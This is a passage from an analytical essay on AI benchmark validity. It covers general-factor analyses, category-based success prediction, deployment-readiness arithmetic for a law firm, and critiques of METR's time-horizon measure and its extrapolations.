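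*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) shows how choices in an analysis can change its conclusion. Before the analysis, Zhu predicted that adjusting for models' release dates would reduce the share of shared variation explained by one general ability by at least 15 percentage points. The drop was 14.9 points when each reasoning setting of a model was counted separately, so Zhu reported that the prediction had failed. Counting each model once gave a drop of 24.1 points, and a smaller sample of models with known training compute gave 16.5. A researcher who chose between these analyses after seeing the results could have reported that the prediction had succeeded.

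### One general ability or several

A more basic objection to any split between lookup and judgment is that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, so the categories may all measure roughly the same ability.

Researchers test this with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that the models correspond to people sitting an exam and the tasks to its questions. The method separates the variation in scores that tasks share from what is specific to each task. If one ability explains all the scores, a single factor will account for most of the shared variation.

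Zhu analysed 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Four, including GDPval, were meant to represent paid work. These four correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with each other, and they did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. But both analyses used scores from Artificial Analysis, so neither independently confirms the other.

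Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested the category labels more directly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept it was supposed to measure. They predicted which held-out questions each model would get right, using either one ability score for a pair of benchmarks or a separate score for each. They evaluated the predictions by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

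Separate scores improved the AUC by only 0.011 for pairs of one knowledge and one reasoning benchmark, and by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. Two reasoning benchmarks therefore differed from each other at least as much as a reasoning benchmark differed from a knowledge one.

Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, sharing a scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same concept. When Desai and colleagues divided the formats into only two groups, benchmarks graded by a model judge and all others, testing the same concept no longer made rankings more similar. Judgment tasks often need a model judge, so a difference that looks like a separate ability to judge could come from the grading.

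The general factor may also be weakening. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks for models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% for models released from September 2024. A second component seemed to separate "breadth of recall" from "depth of search". This is weak evidence for a split between lookup and reasoning, because the later period had only four models, too few to confirm a second factor. The recall group also included grade-school mathematics and programming, which aren't lookup tasks.

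The number of factors researchers find also depends on their rule for counting them and on the tests they include. Zhu notes that *From Benchmarks to Skills* found eight factors in 44 benchmarks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that a single measure of ability would work less well if models took human IQ tests or people took AI benchmarks. None of these analyses was designed to compare lookup with judgment under ambiguity, so they can't rule out that the two are separate abilities.

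### Why correlated scores can hide a gap

Correlation measures whether scores rise and fall together, not how far apart they are. If five successive models score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on lookup and 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% on judgment, the correlation is perfect and a single factor explains all the variation in scores, yet every model scores 30 points lower on judgment. Factor analysis can't detect this gap because the usual method, which Zhu followed, first rescales each benchmark to have the same average.

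A dominant general factor therefore counts against the idea that lookup and judgment are abilities that would rank models differently, but not against the score reading of the claim, which is that models still score well below perfect on judgment tasks.

Benchmark scores can also be correlated because later models are better at everything than earlier ones, even if the benchmarks measure separate abilities. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such analyses is largely a proxy for model size. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for release date reduced the factor's share of the shared variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty range included no reduction, and by Zhu's rule there was still only one factor.

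Zhu then left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others. For the four work benchmarks, a single average explained 77% of the variation between models, and three factors explained 81%. This improvement wasn't specific to work benchmarks, and three factors predicted worse than the average with another family of prediction methods that fitted the data less well.

Lewis argues that benchmark scores can show which model is better but not by how much, because a ten-point rise can represent a small improvement in one part of the scale and a large one in another. A constant 30-point gap therefore doesn't mean that models are always equally far behind on judgment. It could reflect harder questions or stricter marking. *Frontier Lag* (2026) raises a related problem with combining results into one index, which reduces several abilities to a single number. It quotes Epoch AI's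 warning that specialised models can score low on Epoch's general index despite being very capable in their field.

### Predicting success on new questions

One practical way to test a taxonomy is to use its labels to predict which new questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of their 15 models, using only ADeLe's ratings of the questions, including a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared this approach with two that used the question text: a fine-tuned language model and a simpler method based on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The table gives each approach's average AUC across the models, weighted toward stronger models.

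| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model, though they were much cheaper to use and estimated the chances of success more accurately. Their advantage grew as the questions became less familiar. Microsoft reports "approximately 88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues give an AUC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, so Microsoft's figure may be an AUC, not the share of correct predictions.

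These results don't establish that graded demands beat category averages. Zhou and colleagues discuss a model's overall average as the usual baseline, but it assigns every question the same chance of success, so its AUC is always 0.5. An average for each category can do better, and how much better depends on the gap between the categories. For the contract model that scored 98% on lookup and 45% on judgment, predicting from these two averages would give an AUC of 0.88. For o4-mini on Thapa and colleagues' medical questions, where it scored 77% on knowledge and 69% on reasoning, the same method would give only 0.55.

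Category averages can also mislead on new tests. For example, o4-mini's averages would wrongly predict weaker reasoning on the medical benchmarks left after excluding the very hard exam. ADeLe's ratings might avoid this mistake because they record difficulty separately, but a fair test would have to compare both methods on the same unseen questions. It would also need questions on which experts disagree, because Zhou and colleagues scored every answer as either a success or a failure.

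## From category scores to forecasts of deployment readiness

A law firm that wants to hand work to a model has to turn category scores into a forecast about a whole job. The model is ready for deployment if it is reliable enough for that job, given what a mistake would cost. A forecaster can estimate this in five steps:

1. List the tasks in the job and each one's share of the work.
2. Match each task to a category of questions on which someone has tested the model.
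3. Use the cost of an error to decide how reliable the finished job must be.
4. Project the score in each category separately.
5. Adjust the result for human review.

### A ten-step job

Suppose the firm wants a model to write advice for the builder in the warehouse dispute. In eight of the ten steps, the model has to find a stated fact, such as the completion date or the notice period. In the other two, it has to judge whether the delay was reasonable and whether the builder should settle. On the closest benchmark categories, it scores 99% for lookup and 80% for judgment.

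With this mix, the reweighted headline score would be 95.2%. That is the right figure for a firm that sends the model separate questions. But the advice is usable only if all ten steps are right. If errors are independent, the probability of that is 0.99⁸ × 0.80², or 59%.

| Each lookup step | Each judgment step | Whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80% | 59% |
| 100% | 80% | 64% |
| 99% | 90% | 75% |
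| 99% | 100% | 92% |

Removing every lookup error adds about five points, while halving the judgment errors adds almost 16. These gains assume, for convenience, that errors are independent. The model could get as many as 80% of jobs right if it makes all its errors on the same difficult disputes, but only 52% if no two errors fall in the same job.

The matching step is probably the weakest part of the procedure. A benchmark category can have the same name as the firm's task but much easier questions, or it can supply documents that the firm's lawyers would first have to find.

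### The cost of an error

Suppose correct advice saves the firm $1,000 of a lawyer's time and wrong advice costs it $19,000. Using the model without review pays only if it is right more than 95% of the time. This threshold is c/(1 + c) with c = 19, the same rule as for guessing under a penalty. If a mistake costs only as much as a success saves, as it might for an internal note, the threshold falls to 50%, and the model, at 59%, is already good enough.

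Even perfect judgment would leave the job short of the 95% target, because eight lookup steps at 99% each would all succeed only 92% of the time. If all ten steps were equally reliable, each would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. The judgment steps cause most of the failures today, but a firm with strict requirements can't ignore the 1% error rate on lookups.

Projecting each category separately also shows progress that is easy to miss in the headline score. If judgment errors halve every year and lookup accuracy stays the same, the job's success rate rises from 59% to 75% after one year and 83% after two. The headline score would rise only from 95.2% to 97.2% in the first year.

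The forecaster also has to know why each score is below 100%. If the model misses the last 1% of lookup questions only because the answer key is wrong, it may do better on real contracts than on the benchmark. If the judgment key records one expert's opinion and the agreement ceiling is 85%, the model can't score 90%, although a client might accept some of the answers that the key rejects.

Human review can raise the job's success rate without changing the model. If a lawyer checks the two judgment steps and corrects three quarters of the errors, the job succeeds 83% of the time. Checking the eight lookup steps equally well would raise the success rate only to 63%. But checking a judgment may take almost as long as making one.

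### Being right every time

A score of 97% can describe two different models. One is always right on 97 of 100 questions and always wrong on the other three. The other has a 3% chance of failing any question each time it answers. If each model answers every question four times, the first gets 97 questions right all four times and the second about 89. A firm could learn not to give the first model the three questions it fails, but it can't do this with the second, which could fail on any question.

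*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of consistency on questions that most people find easy. Its 544 prompts are grouped into families of four closely related ones. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and with several tries they could solve at least one prompt in every family. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and related prompts, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

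Much of that drop is arithmetic, since four independent answers that each have a 97% chance of being correct will all be correct only 89% of the time. A buyer still needs the lower figure if the job repeats the same kind of step. The drop was far larger for some of the weaker models. One had a gap of 80.1 points between its rates of solving a family at least once and solving it consistently.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and the answer is four. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Neither task is ambiguous, so models can be unreliable for reasons unrelated to judgment. Extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. If one of the firm's eight lookup steps involves reading a date from a photograph of the building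 site, the 99% score for finding clauses is the wrong one to use for that step.

The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they preferred failures that people would find absurd.

### What a saturated benchmark could still measure

Reviewers would save time if a model could flag which of its answers to check. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this on CORE-Bench, in which an agent has to rerun the code behind a published scientific paper and report a result. Accuracy had saturated. The researchers first corrected 15 tasks with errors and dealt with 20 others that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file. On the corrected set of 39 tasks, the best agent still scored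 100% and the next four tied at 97.4%.

Five of the agents were then run repeatedly and asked how confident they were. They succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. None clearly did better than random guessing at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A reviewer who checked only the low-confidence answers would therefore have had to check most of the answers, and would have caught few more errors than by checking the same number at random.

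Accuracy also depended on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. With the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 51.3% in CORE-Agent. A forecast based on the right category but the wrong scaffold could therefore be off by 40 percentage points. GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less than GPT-5.4 on its high setting, though both scored 97.4%.

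The most direct evidence about readiness came from a small randomised experiment. Five researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, with an agent for some and without one for others. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The agent did all the work in 19 of its 25 sessions, apart from some setup that the researchers had reserved for people.

This is a large saving, though someone who saw only the accuracy of nearly 100% might have expected more. The true saving may be larger, because five of the 25 sessions without the agent reached the three-hour limit. But the five participants also wrote the study, and nobody had a verified set of correct results to check the work against. The experiment measured speed, so it doesn't establish that the faster sessions were equally accurate.

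### Research tasks at OpenAI

*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's 46% success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks that its own researchers delegated to agents. Benchmark makers, by contrast, choose their tasks in advance.

OpenAI's data doesn't sort tasks into lookup and judgment, and a forecaster can't guess a success rate from how much judgment a task seems to need. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, which may require judging whether an odd result matters. They succeeded 25% of the time when working on code for serving models, even though programs can test much of that code.

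OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, comes closer to drawing this distinction. OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that OpenAI sorted agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating results, and that agents still rarely did high-level planning. Researchers may have avoided delegating planning because agents were bad at it, or because the researchers wanted to do it themselves.

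An AI intern that can sometimes do several days' work may still succeed on only 46% of tasks that take a few hours, because "can carry out" describes its best performance, not its average. The 46% also covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If they hold back tasks they expect an agent to fail, its success rate across all their work would be lower.

Agents can still be useful at that rate if failures are easy to spot. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the check catches every failure, delegation saves 0.46 × 3 − 0.5 hours, or about 53 minutes per task. If checking takes an hour and a half, delegation loses about seven minutes. These figures exclude the cost of the agents, on which some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

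### METR's time horizon

Many forecasts about longer jobs rely on METR's time horizon instead of category scores. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed it as a way of expressing a model's ability in hours of human work. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as its length. It then runs each agent several times on every task and fits this curve:

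ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length. The model's ability sets α, and β measures how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which the right-hand side is zero.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and β is 0.6. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of 48 minutes and a 99% horizon of just over one minute. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. A note by one of the paper's main authors, published by METR, estimates that measuring it would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each length range, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

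According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people often share METR's time-horizon chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon would mean AI could automate all jobs. Like new hires, the people it timed knew little about each project beforehand, so an experienced employee might do the same work much faster. According to the author's note, some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

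A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks fell into each group could safely delegate the first group and avoid wasting time on retries of the second.

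METR's original tasks are also cleaner than most work because they are self-contained, have complete instructions, and can be scored by a program. Real jobs tend to involve other people and goals that nobody has fully specified. Kwa and colleagues analyzed this "messiness" and found that agents did worse on the messier tasks. A law firm should therefore expect a shorter horizon than the chart gives, even on work that would take a person as long as METR's tasks do. The tests of judgment that METR added in November also support this conclusion.

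Messier or unfamiliar work may shorten the horizon without slowing its growth. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons differed widely. Horizons for tasks that involve using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because of the models' poor perception.

### Statistical objections to the time horizon

Any single horizon estimate is very imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and the much better Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, so the test fails to separate models that users can easily tell apart.

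The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. Including the failed human attempts that METR leaves out would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, and this possible bias remains untested.

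Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question what a doubling of the time horizon means. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For models, tasks that take a person two minutes were almost as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This illustrates Lewis's objection that equal steps on a capability chart may not be equal improvements.

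They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn against assuming that it will mean the same thing on longer tasks. Difficulty could level off again or rise steeply beyond the 30 hours that the tasks then covered. METR also lacked valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Forecasters most need data on the longer tasks, but most of those have no measured time, according to the author's note.

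*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems. It similarly treats the fitted horizons as useful summaries of one benchmark, but not as constants of the model, because they depend on the people and tasks chosen.

### Naam's comparison with real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations convert a model's score on Epoch AI's general capability index into a METR horizon. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The horizon in the original version of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, was more than 110 times too long for both.

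Extrapolation put the task length for the best models of 1 September at 26.7 hours. On real tasks, the agents reached 80% reliability only when the tasks took a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI or nine at Google. The extrapolated length was therefore 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Naam attributes the gap to a bias in benchmarks towards clearly defined tasks that a program can mark.

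The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of 80%. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon was probably around two hours, ten times their 80% horizon. A few impossible tasks could produce a difference like that. Suppose 15% of the requests given to the model with a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes are impossible whatever their length, perhaps because a file is missing. Its 50% horizon falls to about two hours and 40 minutes, but its 80% horizon falls to ten minutes.

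Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison, along with doubts about the capability index and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other companies. The first objection matters more for measuring ability than for judging readiness for deployment. Impossible requests are a poor test of a model's ability, but they are part of the job, and a system that attempts them without asking for the missing file is less ready for deployment. For a firm deciding what to delegate next month, the 12-minute figure is a better guide than the 26.7-hour one.

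### Forecasts that were too low

A forecaster who only discounts benchmarks risks expecting too little progress. In the nine months after Kwa and colleagues published their paper, time horizons grew about sixfold, according to the author's note that METR published. The long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months implied growth of only 2.4 to 2.8 times.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, also underestimated progress. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20, but Cotra went higher in case progress had sped up. By early March, as *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. That was half the December forecast, so one doubling in the remaining ten months would reach it. The interval ran from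 5.3 to 66 hours, so the jump could partly have been noise, but Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative.

Both examples come from one measure over about a year, so they are weak evidence that forecasts will keep being too low. They also involve software tasks that a program can score, and progress might not be as fast on the firm's judgment steps. They are still some evidence against expecting slow progress just because a score is low today.

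### What each side may infer

People who expect rapid automation can rely on the growth of the time horizon more than on its level. The doubling time holds up against most of the statistical objections, but the chart is not evidence that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do a lawyer's working day. Sceptics can fairly say that agents are much less dependable on real work than the extrapolations imply, though that doesn't mean the gap will last.

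How long the gap lasts depends on how fast real-world reliability grows. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the horizon for real work doubles every four months, the rate Newsroom America reports for METR's original chart, it will reach the current benchmark level in about 20 months. If it doubles once a year, it will take about five years.

OpenAI's data support both answers, depending on the level of reliability. Success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. If the tasks stayed equally hard, METR's curve with β at 0.6 implies that the horizon doubled about every four months. At 80% success, however, Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

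The law firm therefore needs a different forecast for each way of using the model. If a lawyer will check every piece of advice quickly and cheaply, the faster trend at around 50% is the relevant one. If the advice will go straight to the builder and has to be right 95% of the time, the firm should give more weight to the slower trend, though even that trend is for a much lower standard than the firm needs.
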